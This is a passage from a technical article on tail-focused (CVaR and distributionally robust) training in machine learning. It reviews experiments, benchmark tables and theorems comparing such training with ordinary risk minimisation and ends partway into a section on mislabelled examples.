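The tail can also consist of people who have nothing in common except an unlucky outcome. Suppose a disease returns in 10% of patients, and nothing in their records helps predict which ones. A model that gives every patient a relapse probability of 0.1 has a log loss of 2.30 on those who relapse and 0.11 on the others, so its mean loss is 0.33. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 2.30, because the patients who relapse are the worst 10%. Giving everyone a probability of 0.5 achieves the lowest possible CVaR, 0.69. That choice protects against a future in which every patient relapses, although their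 records look the same as before. If the mix of patients is all that can change, the original model's mean loss will stay at 0.33, and doubling it for robustness would be a mistake.

### Digits, crime rates and dog breeds

Duchi and Namkoong tested robust training on three real datasets. They used the chi-square objective (k = 2), a related method, rather than CVaR.

The digit experiment used a linear classifier trained on features from a neural network. The training set always contained 60,000 images, of which 0% to 10% were typed digits and the rest handwritten. It compared the error on typed digits under ERM and under the chi-square objective with ρ = 50. By the conversion α = 1/(1 + 2ρ), a ball of this radius covers every subpopulation that makes up at least about 1% of the population.

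| Typed share of training data | All typed digits: ERM | Robust | Digit 9: ERM | Robust | Digit 6: ERM | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% | 35.63% | 38.39% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% | 21.06% | 14.27% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% | 7.97% | 7.97% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% | 1.77% | 0.39% |

With 10% typed digits, the kind of shift that the guarantee covers, robust training cut the error by 71%. On handwritten digits, the error rose by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points and stayed below 1%.

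The guarantee does not apply when the training data contain no typed digits, because reweighting cannot add new kinds of input. Robust training lowered the error only from 17.35% to 16.78%, and the error on the digit 6 rose by almost three points. Any benefit depends on whether the hard handwritten digits happen to resemble typed ones. Adding 60 typed images, six per digit, lowered ERM's error to 12.14%, a far larger improvement than robust training achieved without them.

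The gains were not always strong, and Duchi and Namkoong suspect this is because the typed digits differ from the worst case the objective prepares the model for.

The task in the second dataset is to predict communities' rates of violent crime from 122 attributes. Over 50 random splits into 1,800 training and 318 test communities, the robust linear model had a median absolute error similar to or slightly above that of ERM with standard regularisation, but its largest errors were much smaller. As ρ grew, the maximum error fell while the median rose slowly. The training and test communities came from the same population, so this result shows smaller tail errors without a distribution shift.

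The third task was to recognise 120 dog breeds, with 100 training photographs of each. A prediction counted as correct if the true breed was among the model's top five guesses. Robust training raised accuracy on the hardest breed from 3% under ERM to about 17%, and average accuracy from 28% to 38%. The gain in average accuracy is unexpected, because the method is supposed to trade average performance for tail performance. Duchi and Namkoong conjecture that the objective also reduced overfitting by acting as a regulariser. Robust training may also have partly corrected a class imbalance, since they trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each breed, with 119 negative examples for every positive one.

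One simulation changed the relation between inputs and labels instead of the mix of groups. Linear classifiers were fitted to 100 examples with five inputs each and 10% of the labels flipped at random, and the true boundary between the classes was then rotated. ERM had the lowest mean loss without rotation, and the objective with k = 1.5 had the lowest under large rotations. Reweighting can represent a rotation because the random flips put both labels into the training distribution for every input. At ρ = 0.5, the chi-square ball contains rotations of up to about 25 degrees, but it would contain none without the flips.

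### When badly served groups leave

Many systems retrain on data from their own users. If users who get poor results leave, their group contributes less data to the next model and may get even worse results. Hashimoto and colleagues model this process in rounds. The expected number of users in a group in the next round is

current users × share who stay + new users,

and the share who stay falls as the group's loss rises.

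In one example, half the users have the value −1 and half have the value 1. The model predicts a single number θ, the loss is the squared error, and a share e^(−loss) of each group stays each round. ERM predicts the mean, which is 0 while the groups are equal, so both groups have a loss of 1. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the mean moves towards it, its loss falls and a larger share of its members stays. The imbalance grows by about 10% per round near equality, and keeps growing until the model fits one group at the other's expense.

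CVaR prevents this if α is no larger than the smaller group's share. The worst cases then all come from whichever group has the higher loss, so the best prediction stays at 0. Both groups lose users at the same rate and gain the same number of new ones, which shrinks the imbalance by 63% per round.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated two groups of 1,000 users that a classifier initially served equally well. After 500 rounds of retraining with ERM, one group had almost disappeared from the data. They proposed the chi-square objective instead of CVaR, with the same radius that Zhai and colleagues later used for a given smallest group. Their guarantee covers all rounds if the developer knows a lower bound on the smallest group's share. The method improved minority users' satisfaction and reduced the growth of disparities in a test with human participants on a text autocomplete system.

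These results give a reason to protect the tail even if the population is stable at the start, but they depend on how users respond. ERM's fair solution is unstable only if a small change in group sizes changes the losses enough and users react strongly enough to the difference. If few users leave because of errors, ERM may not amplify an imbalance.

### Benchmarks with known groups

Several standard benchmarks divide the test data into predefined groups and report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any group. In Waterbirds, the model must distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, but most training photographs show waterbirds against water and landbirds against land. In CelebA, it must recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, but few of the men are blond. In MultiNLI, it must decide whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words often accompany contradictions.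 In CivilComments, it must decide whether an online comment is toxic, and mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with toxicity. A model that relies on these correlations does well on average but badly on the groups where they don't hold.

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) compared CVaR training with ERM and with group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among labelled groups. It also introduced JTT, which briefly trains an ERM model, then trains a new model that counts every example the first one misclassified several times. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

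| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% (97.3%) | 47.2% (95.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) | 57.4% (92.6%) |
| CVaR | 75.9% (96.0%) | 64.4% (82.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) |
| JTT | 86.7% (93.3%) | 81.1% (88.0%) | 72.6% (78.6%) | 69.3% (91.1%) |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

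CVaR improves on ERM in all four tasks, but on average it closes only about a fifth of the gap between ERM and group DRO, while JTT closes three-quarters. CVaR's one large gain, on CelebA, came with a 13-point drop in average accuracy. The settings for all the methods were chosen using group labels in the validation data. Liu and colleagues add that on CivilComments, balancing the labels did about as well as group DRO.

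Zhai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with different groups and models:

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | CVaR | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 67.3% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 67.8% |
| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 65.6% |

CelebA again shows a clear gain, but average accuracy drops from 95% to 83% with CVaR. The small gain on CivilComments did not recur, and CVaR was slightly worse than ERM there, though the difference is well within the reported uncertainty. Zhai and colleagues attribute much of CVaR's weakness to outliers such as mislabelled examples.

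To find the reason, Liu and colleagues compared the examples that each method emphasises. On Waterbirds, the worst group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the training data. The best tail fraction was 0.2, so at least 94% of the tail had to come from other groups. At some points in training, the tail contained only about 20% of the worst group, which is what a random fifth of the data would contain. JTT's misclassified examples included 87.5% of the worst group. On CelebA, the best tail fraction was 0.00852, equal to the share of blond men in the training set, but the tail contained only 13% of them, compared with 95% for JTT's misclassified examples.

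The CVaR tail also changes throughout training, whereas JTT fixes its list once. When Liu and colleagues updated JTT's list during training, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and to 72.1% with updates every 20. It was 86.8% with updates every 30 epochs and 88.6% with updates every 50. Frequent changes therefore seem to be part of the problem, although this test covers only one dataset.

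These benchmarks keep the groups fixed and change only their importance. Changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes can be harder to handle. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) studies such changes in tabular data and cites evidence that DRO with chi-square, Kullback-Leibler and Wasserstein sets is ineffective against real shifts in these data. The relation in a new population can differ greatly from the one under the worst-case reweighting of the old population.

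### Smaller uncertainty sets

Raising α shrinks the CVaR set, which can remove implausible shifts but may also exclude the shift that matters. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) describes the same difficulty for any set defined by distance alone. A ball large enough to include the relevant shifts may also include changes that the process behind the data could never produce. Since a smaller ball may omit relevant shifts, a better set would have a different shape.

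Group DRO uses only mixtures of known groups. In the example with 1,000 people, it would compare the group's mean loss with that of everyone else and choose model A, whose worst-group loss is 1.5 instead of 1.95. Group DRO requires group labels and does not directly protect unlabelled groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) relaxes this requirement by giving each training example a probability of belonging to each group. On CelebA, this method's worst-group accuracy was 1.3 points higher than that of group DRO with definite labels, so uncertain labels do not necessarily reduce worst-group accuracy.

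Another restriction lets only the mix of inputs change, so the factor L may depend on the input but not on the outcome. With the same maximum of 1/α, the worst case is the CVaR of the *average* loss for each kind of input. Because the loss is averaged over outcomes, a case no longer falls in the tail just because its outcome was unlikely. In the relapse example, the average loss is 0.33 for every patient, so the objective is 0.33 at every α, and the model still predicts the correct probability of 0.1.

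The average loss for each kind of input is hard to estimate. If no two patients have the same record, each average is based on a single outcome, and the objective on the training sample reduces to ordinary CVaR. One therefore has to assume that similar inputs have similar average losses, and to decide what counts as similar. This set also gives no protection if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes.

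*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) allows only reweightings that a simple function can describe. The worst case may then emphasise waterbirds on land, for example, but not an arbitrary list of difficult photographs. With settings chosen by average validation accuracy alone, without group labels, both versions of the method had a worst-group accuracy of about 69% on Waterbirds, compared with 64% for CVaR. On CelebA, they reached 52% and 56%, compared with 34%. With the most group labels available for tuning, they reached about 85% on Waterbirds and 80% on CelebA, compared with 74% and 63% for CVaR. Restricting the reweightings therefore improved on CVaR with and without group labels, but the method still did better with the labels.

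### CVaR over environments

Training data often come from identifiable environments, such as hospitals, regions or days. One can compute the average loss in each environment and then minimise the CVaR of these averages. At α = 0.1, this is the mean loss over the worst 10% of environments, weighted by size. As α goes to 0, the objective becomes that of group DRO with environments as groups. Quantile risk minimisation, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed in 2022, instead minimises a quantile (the VaR) of the environments' losses. Both methods average out noise in individual examples, because a hard example affects the objective only through its environment's average loss.

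An environment can still have a high average loss just because its outcomes are noisy. Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, addresses this problem for linear regression. The mean squared error in an environment has two parts:

mean squared error = (mean error)² + variance of the error.

The mean error shows how far the environment's shift pushes predictions off target, and the variance includes noise that no model can remove. Anchor regression, an earlier method, minimises the average variance plus γ times the average squared mean error. A larger γ protects against larger shifts in every direction. CVaR anchor regression replaces the second average with a CVaR:

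average variance + γ · CVaR_α(squared mean error).

Londschien gives an example with two inputs and hidden factors that affect both the inputs and the outcome. In 90% of the data, the environment shifts the first input up or down by 1, and the outcome's own noise has a variance of 2. In the other 10%, it shifts the second input by 3, and this variance is 1. Working out the expected squared errors gives:

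| Method | Common environments | Rare environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| CVaR of environment losses, α = 0.1 | 3.21 | 3.21 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 3.45 | 2.45 |

Minimising the CVaR of the total losses gives nearly the same result as ERM, because the noise makes the common environments look as bad as the rare ones. Ordinary anchor regression needs γ = 10 to cover the rare shift, and that setting also guards against large shifts of the first input that never occurred. CVaR anchor regression covers the rare shift at γ = 1 and has a lower error in both kinds of environment than anchor regression at γ = 10.

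CVaR anchor regression still has a higher loss in its worst environment than ERM has in its own, 3.45 compared with 3.22. But if the rare shift occurred with the average amount of noise, every value in the last column would be 0.9 higher, and CVaR anchor regression would have the lower error, 3.35 compared with 4.07. Londschien proves the corresponding guarantee for any shift in a set determined by α and γ. When γ is above 1, this set includes shifts larger than those in training, which reweighting environments could not represent.

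The guarantee assumes a linear structure in which environments shift the variables without changing how they depend on one another. CVaR adds nothing if the shifts have an elliptical distribution, such as a normal one, because ordinary anchor regression with a larger γ then gives the same model. When the square of an environment's average error is estimated from a sample, it exceeds the true value on average by the variance of the errors divided by the number of examples, so a small, noisy environment can enter the tail by chance.

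### Robust training compared with ERM in theory

Most theory of DRO bounds the worst-case loss, whereas a developer wants to know the loss on the actual test distribution. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, bound the excess loss there, meaning the amount by which a model's loss exceeds the lowest achievable one. They study Wasserstein balls instead of f-divergence balls. Let d be the distance between the training and test distributions, r the radius of the ball and K the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the input. In simplified form, their bounds are

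ERM: K · d + C  
DRO: K · (d − r)₊ + penalty(r) + C′,

where C and C′ do not depend on r and include the error from using a finite sample. The term (d − r)₊ is the distance that remains between the ball and the test distribution. Increasing r reduces it to zero but raises the penalty for caution. Once the ball contains the test distribution, a larger radius only makes the bound worse.

Li and colleagues also construct a case in which ERM's excess loss grows in proportion to d, so the dependence on d in their ERM bound cannot be improved in general. But comparing two upper bounds does not prove that DRO has the lower loss on a particular test set. The theorem also does not cover CVaR, although α has a similar role to r. Lowering α can bring the test distribution into the set, but it also raises the CVaR of every model whose losses vary.

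The radius that minimises the DRO bound depends on d, which cannot be determined from the training data. Li and colleagues therefore compare methods that receive the same partial information about the shift. DRO has the better guarantee when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known but the size is badly underestimated. It sets an acceptable loss on the training distribution and limits how fast the loss may grow with distance from that distribution.

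### Choosing α, k and ρ

In practice, CVaR often works better when α is much larger than the share of the smallest group that matters, although the guarantee is a reason to set α to that share. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, while the worst group's share of the data is 0.012. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues got their best CVaR result with α = 0.1, while their smallest group's share is about 0.008. Liu and colleagues used different groups and models on the same dataset and found that setting α to the smallest group's share worked best. A small α leaves few examples to learn from and gives more weight to each one, including any that are wrong, and these drawbacks can outweigh a formal guarantee for the smallest group.

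For k and ρ, Duchi and Namkoong consider a general theory of the right choice an open question and offer two practical rules. The first needs no group labels:

1. Sort the examples by outcome and divide them into five groups of equal size.
2. Set aside 20% of each group for validation, and train on the rest together with various values of k and ρ.
3. Score each model by its loss on the worst of the five validation sets.

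In a simulation with a 10% minority, this rule lowered the minority's loss while raising the average loss very little. In a simulation with a continuum of groups, it was somewhat too conservative. The rule relies on outcomes differing between groups. If a group has the same range of outcomes as everyone else, its members are spread over all five validation sets, and high loss on that group may not show up in any of them.

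The other rule chooses k and ρ using a small additional sample from a population that is harder than average. Duchi and Namkoong trained on 1,000 examples and used 100 examples from a moderately unusual group to make this choice. The chosen model also did well on a much rarer group that never appeared in training. But the groups in this simulation differed along a single line, so the additional sample was shifted in the same direction as the rare group. A sample from an unrelated group would probably be less useful.

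The benchmark results above mostly rely on group labels in the validation data. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings for CVaR by average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. These settings typically had weaker regularisation and longer training, so the models fitted their training examples more closely.

Zhai and colleagues compared selection rules for ERM and DRO on CelebA, with α fixed at 0.2. The entries are worst-group accuracies.

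| Training method | Selected with group labels | Selected by average accuracy | Selected by lowest validation CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9% | 45.8% | 44.8% |
| CVaR | 49.9% | 39.3% | 38.7% |
| Chi-square | 63.4% | 20.7% | 21.4% |

Without group labels, ERM was the best of the three methods under either rule. Selecting by CVaR did not help because a model with a lower limit can have a higher loss for the group, which is why model B won in the example with 1,000 people. Selecting by accuracy on the worst share of the data does not help either, since it amounts to selecting by average accuracy. Zhai and colleagues cite a theorem that, for every selection rule, there is some set of groups for which the selected model is no better than the one with the highest average accuracy. They conclude that a provably better rule needs prior knowledge of the groups.

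This can require little labelled data. Liu and colleagues cut the labelled validation set for JTT to 119 photographs on Waterbirds, a tenth of its original size, and worst-group accuracy stayed at 86.9%. With half as many photographs, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 labelled photographs were enough for a worst-group accuracy of 82.2%. They did not repeat this test for CVaR. Its tail changes during training, so it may need more labels to tune.

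## Why does tail-focused training often return the same classifier as ordinary training?

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, which corresponds to the zero-one loss, where an error counts as 1 and a correct prediction as 0. Under this loss, the classifier with the lowest average loss also has the lowest CVaR, so tail-focused training has no advantage. Real training uses other losses, and whether the two methods then return the same classifier depends on the model and how closely it fits the data.

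### CVaR of the zero-one loss

Take a deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same input the same label, and let R be its error rate. If R is at most α, all its errors fit into the tail. The tail's total loss is then R, and dividing by α gives a CVaR of R/α. If R is larger than α, the tail consists entirely of errors and their average is 1. Therefore

CVaR_α = min(1, R/α).

The classifier with the fewest errors also has the lowest possible CVaR. At α = 0.2, for example, a classifier with 5% errors has a CVaR of 0.25 and one with 8% errors has a CVaR of 0.40. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) add in *Boosted CVaR Classification* that the two objectives have the same minimisers if the lowest error rate is below α. If the lowest error rate is α or higher, every classifier has a CVaR of 1. At α = 0.05, for instance, the classifiers with 5% and 8% errors both have a CVaR of 1, so CVaR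 does not distinguish between them.

This can be the wrong choice for a group. Suppose the 5% classifier makes all its errors within one fifth of the population, while the 8% classifier errs equally often everywhere. The first misclassifies 25% of that group and the second 8%, yet CVaR at α = 0.2 favours the first. The second classifier's tail includes errors from the whole population, so its CVaR is five times its error rate in any group.

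The same problem affects the worst case over any f-divergence ball, because under the zero-one loss the error rate R determines the entire distribution of losses. If an objective depends only on this distribution and never falls when a correct prediction becomes wrong, it can't be lower for a classifier with a higher R.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the worst-case error over such a ball rises strictly with R until it reaches 1. Their proof replaces the weights on all errors by their average, and does the same for the correct predictions. This leaves the reweighted error unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, because f is convex, so the worst case needs only two different weights. For chi-square, solving for them gives

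worst-case error = R + √(2ρR(1 − R)), or 1 if this exceeds 1.

| Error rate R | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Chi-square, ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 8% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 1 | 1 |

The relation holds on a finite sample too.

### Surrogate losses can change the choice

The zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot minimise it, and training uses a surrogate such as the log loss. The CVaR of a surrogate can rank classifiers differently. Suppose the 5% classifier has a log loss of 4.0 on its errors and 0.1 elsewhere, while the 8% classifier has a log loss of 1.0 on its errors and 0.3 elsewhere.

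| | 5% classifier | 8% classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log loss | 0.295 | 0.356 |
| CVaR of log loss, α = 0.2 | 1.075 | 0.580 |
| CVaR of zero-one loss, α = 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Error rate in the group | 25% | 8% |

CVaR training would now select the 8% classifier because that classifier is less confident when it is wrong. The 8% classifier also happens to serve the group better, but CVaR training would still select it if all its errors were in the group.

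This exception no longer applies if the model is flexible enough. In the earlier example of unpredictable relapses, ERM gives every patient a relapse probability of 0.1. Minimising the CVaR of the log loss raises this prediction to 0.33 at α = 0.3 and to 0.5 at any α up to 0.2. The prediction never passes 0.5, so "relapse" never becomes the more likely label.

Hu and colleagues' second theorem generalises this. It concerns calibrated losses, for which ERM with unlimited data and an unrestricted model yields the Bayes classifier, the one that predicts the most probable label for every input. The theorem assumes that:

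- training has access to the full distribution P;
- the model can represent any measurable function of the input;
- f is differentiable;
- the loss is calibrated and treats all labels alike, as the logistic and hinge losses and cross-entropy do.

Every robust solution then agrees with the Bayes classifier on inputs that have positive probability under the worst-case distribution, and at least one robust solution agrees with it on every input.

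Suppose, for contradiction, that the robust model predicts label b for some input, although label a is more probable under P. This can be optimal only if the worst-case weights make b at least as probable as a, so b must have the larger weight. But b has the smaller loss because the model predicts it. Moving some weight from b to a would therefore raise the expected loss, so these weights cannot be the worst case.

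The theorem as stated does not cover CVaR, because CVaR's step function is not differentiable at 1/α. Hu and colleagues use the derivative to show that the shift from b to a stays within the ball, but convexity is enough for this step because the shift brings the two weights closer together and preserves their mean. The conclusion therefore also holds for CVaR if the robust model is optimal against some worst-case reweighting. It is of little use for ties, such as the probability of 0.5 for every patient, where a tiny estimation error can decide the label.

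### A steeper loss

The third theorem drops the unrestricted model and the unlimited data. It applies to any model with a single real-valued output, including a neural network, and a differentiable loss. At a stationary point of the robust objective, where the gradient is zero, the worst-case weight on an example is a non-decreasing function h of its loss. The gradient is thus the same as for ERM with a new loss whose slope is

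h(ℓ) × slope of ℓ.

Hu and colleagues call this a steeper loss, and the robust solution is also a stationary point of ERM with it. For CVaR, h is 0 below the threshold η and 1/α above it, so the steeper loss is (ℓ − η)₊/α, the term from the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. This loss isn't known before training, because η depends on the solution.

If the original loss is convex, calibrated and a function of the margin, the steeper loss is also calibrated, provided that an example on the decision boundary has positive weight. The log loss at the boundary is 0.69, so this condition holds when VaR is below 0.69. A model that gives both labels a probability of 0.5 has a CVaR of 0.69. If the model class includes this model, the minimum CVaR is at most 0.69, and VaR never exceeds CVaR. The condition therefore holds at a global minimum of CVaR unless no model has a lower CVaR than this uninformative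 one.

Minimising a calibrated loss is guaranteed to give the Bayes classifier only with enough data and a flexible enough model. Otherwise, ERM on the original loss and ERM on the steeper one can give different decision boundaries. Hu and colleagues warn that the steeper loss is also more sensitive to outliers.

The equivalence does not extend to regression, because developers train and test with the same loss, and that loss takes many values. Suppose the outcome is 10 for a tenth of cases and 0 for the rest, again with no way to tell them apart. Under squared error, ERM predicts 1 and CVaR training at α = 0.1 predicts 5. The second prediction lowers the CVaR of the squared error from 81 to 25, and the test measures the full reduction because it uses the same loss. In the relapse example, the corresponding change from 0.1 to 0.5 did not improve any labels.

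### When robust training did change the classifier

Hu and colleagues tested linear classifiers on eight datasets, using cross-entropy loss and a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.5. They compared ERM, f-divergence DRO, and a version of DRO that can reweight only whole categories. The table gives error rates in per cent for four of the datasets. The last three columns show the worst-case error rates over changes in the mix of classes.

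| Dataset | Average: ERM | f-divergence | Categories | Worst mix: ERM | f-divergence | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4 | 26.7 | 33.4 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 36.7 |
| satimage | 25.2 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 39.5 | 47.9 | 39.6 |
| letter | 14.3 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 36.6 | 34.7 | 22.5 |
| MNIST | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 14.4 | 15.9 | 13.8 |

F-divergence training did change these restricted models, but it raised the average error on all eight datasets. The first theorem implies that it could not have lowered the worst-case zero-one error over the ball. It did achieve the lowest worst-case *surrogate* loss, the quantity it minimised.

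Reweighting whole categories lowered the error under the worst class mix on seven of the eight datasets, but raised the average error on most of them. The equivalence with ordinary training fails here because the objective depends on which categories the errors fall in as well as on how many there are. This method requires someone to name the categories in advance.

### Randomised classifiers

Zhai and colleagues keep the CVaR set but use a randomised classifier, which draws one of several models for each prediction. Its expected zero-one loss on an example can therefore be any number between 0 and 1. They illustrate this with five models that are each 90% accurate, at least four of which are right on every example. Each model alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 0.1. If the classifier draws each model with equal probability, its error probability is at most 0.2 on every example, so the CVaR falls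 to 0.2 while the average error stays at 10%.

For a given average error R, randomising a classifier never raises its CVaR. CVaR weights each example by at most 1/α, so a randomised classifier's CVaR is at most min(1, R/α), which is the CVaR of a deterministic classifier with the same average error.

In this example, a deterministic majority vote of the same five models makes no errors, so it does better than randomising. Randomising beats the vote only on examples that most of the models get wrong. If three of the five models fail on an example, a random draw has an error probability of 0.6, whereas the vote is always wrong. The benefit also depends on computing CVaR from each example's error probability. Drawing one model and using it for every example gives a deterministic classifier with a CVaR of 1.

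To find suitable models, Zhai and colleagues use boosting, which trains models in sequence and gives more weight to examples that earlier models got wrong. For a fixed set of models, choosing the mixture with the lowest CVaR is a linear programme. Its dual looks for the example weights, each at most 1/(αn), under which even the best of these models has the highest possible error. The same pair of problems underlies LPBoost, an older boosting algorithm. Training proceeds as follows:

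1. Train a model with equal weights on all examples.
2. Solve the dual problem to find the weights that are hardest for the models trained so far.
3. Train a new model with these weights, and return to step 2 until there are T models.
4. Choose the probability of drawing each model by minimising CVaR on validation data.

Suppose the training procedure can reach a weighted error of at most g for any weights. A version that smooths the weights then guarantees a training CVaR of at most g + δ with (32/δ²) · log(1/α) models, provided δ is not very large. For δ = 0.1 and α = 0.1, that is about 7,400 models.

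α-AdaLPBoost, a variant that requires less computation, sets each weight in proportion to e^(η × past errors), where η is now a step size. Its models don't depend on α, so a developer who changes α needs to repeat only step 4. Its guarantee for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.1 still requires about 540 models.

The experiments used far fewer models, with 100 each for COMPAS and CIFAR-10 and 50 each for CelebA and CIFAR-100. At small α, the test CVaR of the zero-one loss was much lower than for a single ERM model on all four datasets. At large α, the two were nearly equal because almost all the probability went to the first model, which is the ERM model. Progress on the CIFAR datasets was slow after 30 models, and training 30 models took three to six times as long as ERM.

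Part of the gain at small α follows from the definition, since a deterministic model with an error rate above α always has a CVaR zero-one loss of 1. The comparison includes a single ERM model but not a majority vote, which would have been a more informative baseline. Zhai and colleagues observe that the tail improved at the expense of examples in the majority group. They also point out that people can exploit a random decision, for instance by reapplying for a credit card until they are approved.

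### When no training loss is left

Large networks pose a separate problem because they can interpolate, meaning they fit every training example almost perfectly. For non-negative losses, CVaR is at most 1/α times the mean, so if the mean training loss is 0.0001 and α = 0.1, the training CVaR is at most 0.001. Such a model is nearly optimal for both objectives, although its losses on new examples from a rare group may be large. Unlike the zero-one equivalence, which would persist with unlimited data, this problem is a failure to generalise from a limited sample.

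Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that, under standard settings, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the worst group's training examples correctly. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Training | Waterbirds: ERM | Group DRO | CelebA: ERM | Group DRO | MultiNLI: ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
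| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | not reported | not reported |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Under standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 17 points, so the training objective can still affect a network that fits the training set perfectly. The paper describes group DRO as bringing no improvement under these settings, which is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI.

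A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit to the training data, and the two objectives then lead to errors on different examples. ERM fits the rare group poorly. With early stopping on Waterbirds, its accuracy on that group's *training* examples was 7.1%, compared with 74.2% for group DRO. Regularisation alone therefore lowered worst-group accuracy on the two image tasks. Each row overstates the advantage of group DRO, because ERM does better with other settings. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately, ERM reached 63.7%, 47.8% and 66.4%, still 11 to 41 points behind group DRO.

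Even a regularised model overfits small groups more than large ones. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Adding C/√(group size) to each group's loss, with C tuned, raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%. CVaR cannot use this correction without group labels, but it needs regularisation for the same reason as group DRO. The linear classifier that Levy and colleagues trained on ImageNet avoided the problem because it still misclassified more than 100,000 training examples, so a substantial tail remained.

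### Why the weights can drop out entirely

Many different models can fit the same training set perfectly. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that in some settings generalised reweighting doesn't affect which of these models training finds. Generalised reweighting is any method that repeatedly takes steps to reduce a weighted average of the losses, with weights that may change over time. It includes CVaR, other forms of DRO and training with fixed weights.

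Their simplest theorem concerns a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each gradient step adds some combination of the input vectors to the parameters. The example weights affect how much of each vector a step adds, but the total change is always a combination of these vectors, and only one such combination fits all the data.

For example, let the inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with outcome 3 for both. The parameters (1, 1, 2), (3, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3) all fit perfectly. Starting from zero, training can reach only the first, because neither of the others is a combination of the two inputs. If one example has ten times the weight of the other, training takes a different path to the same model.

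This theorem requires only that the training loss goes to zero, so it covers CVaR. The mean loss never exceeds CVaR, so training that drives CVaR to zero also drives the mean to zero and produces the ERM model. The result applies to regression too. Zhai and colleagues checked it with a linear model on six MNIST images, five of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1. ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

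The other results need stronger conditions:

| Setting | Main conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide fully connected network, squared loss | every example's weight settles at a positive value; small learning rate | predictions approach those of ERM as the width grows |
| The same network with a penalty on parameter changes | average training loss falls below ε | predictions differ from unpenalised ERM by order √ε |
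| Linear classifier, logistic loss | no weight tends to zero; training loss does; the direction of the parameters converges | the classifier with the largest margin, as under ERM |

Exact CVaR may not satisfy the conditions on the weights in the first and third rows, because it gives most examples a weight of zero at each step and the examples in the tail can keep changing. Mixing CVaR with the average loss keeps every weight positive. In the six-image test, all three methods ended at the same parameters with a penalty coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 10, they ended at different parameters but no longer fitted the training data perfectly. This agrees with what Sagawa and colleagues found for strong penalties.

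The theorems assume training without early stopping, and the results for networks apply only to very wide ones that behave almost like linear models. Ordinary networks can behave differently, as the 17-point gain on Waterbirds shows. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping helps on some easy tasks, but cite studies of real applications in which reweighting rarely beat ERM even with early stopping. Zhai's doctoral thesis, *Contextures* (2025), restates the view that reweighting usually fails to work as expected under distribution shift, but it is not independent confirmation because Zhai was also the lead author of the 2022 paper.

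In these theorems, the final model depends on the data and the starting point, so Zhai and colleagues suggest collecting more data or starting from a pretrained model. Another option is to change the classification loss. The logistic loss falls exponentially as a correct prediction becomes more confident. If the loss instead falls only as a power of the confidence, the final direction of a linear classifier does depend on the weights, provided they converge to positive values.

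## What happens when the hardest examples are mislabelled?

A model that has learned the right pattern gives a wrong label a low probability, so mislabelled examples tend to have high losses. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong and all of them fall among the worst 10% of losses. CVaR at α = 0.1 multiplies the weight of each tail example by 10, which raises the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight from 2% to 20%. If their gradients are about as large as those of the other tail examples, they contribute about a fifth of the total gradient. At α = 0.02, mislabelled examples could make up the entire tail.

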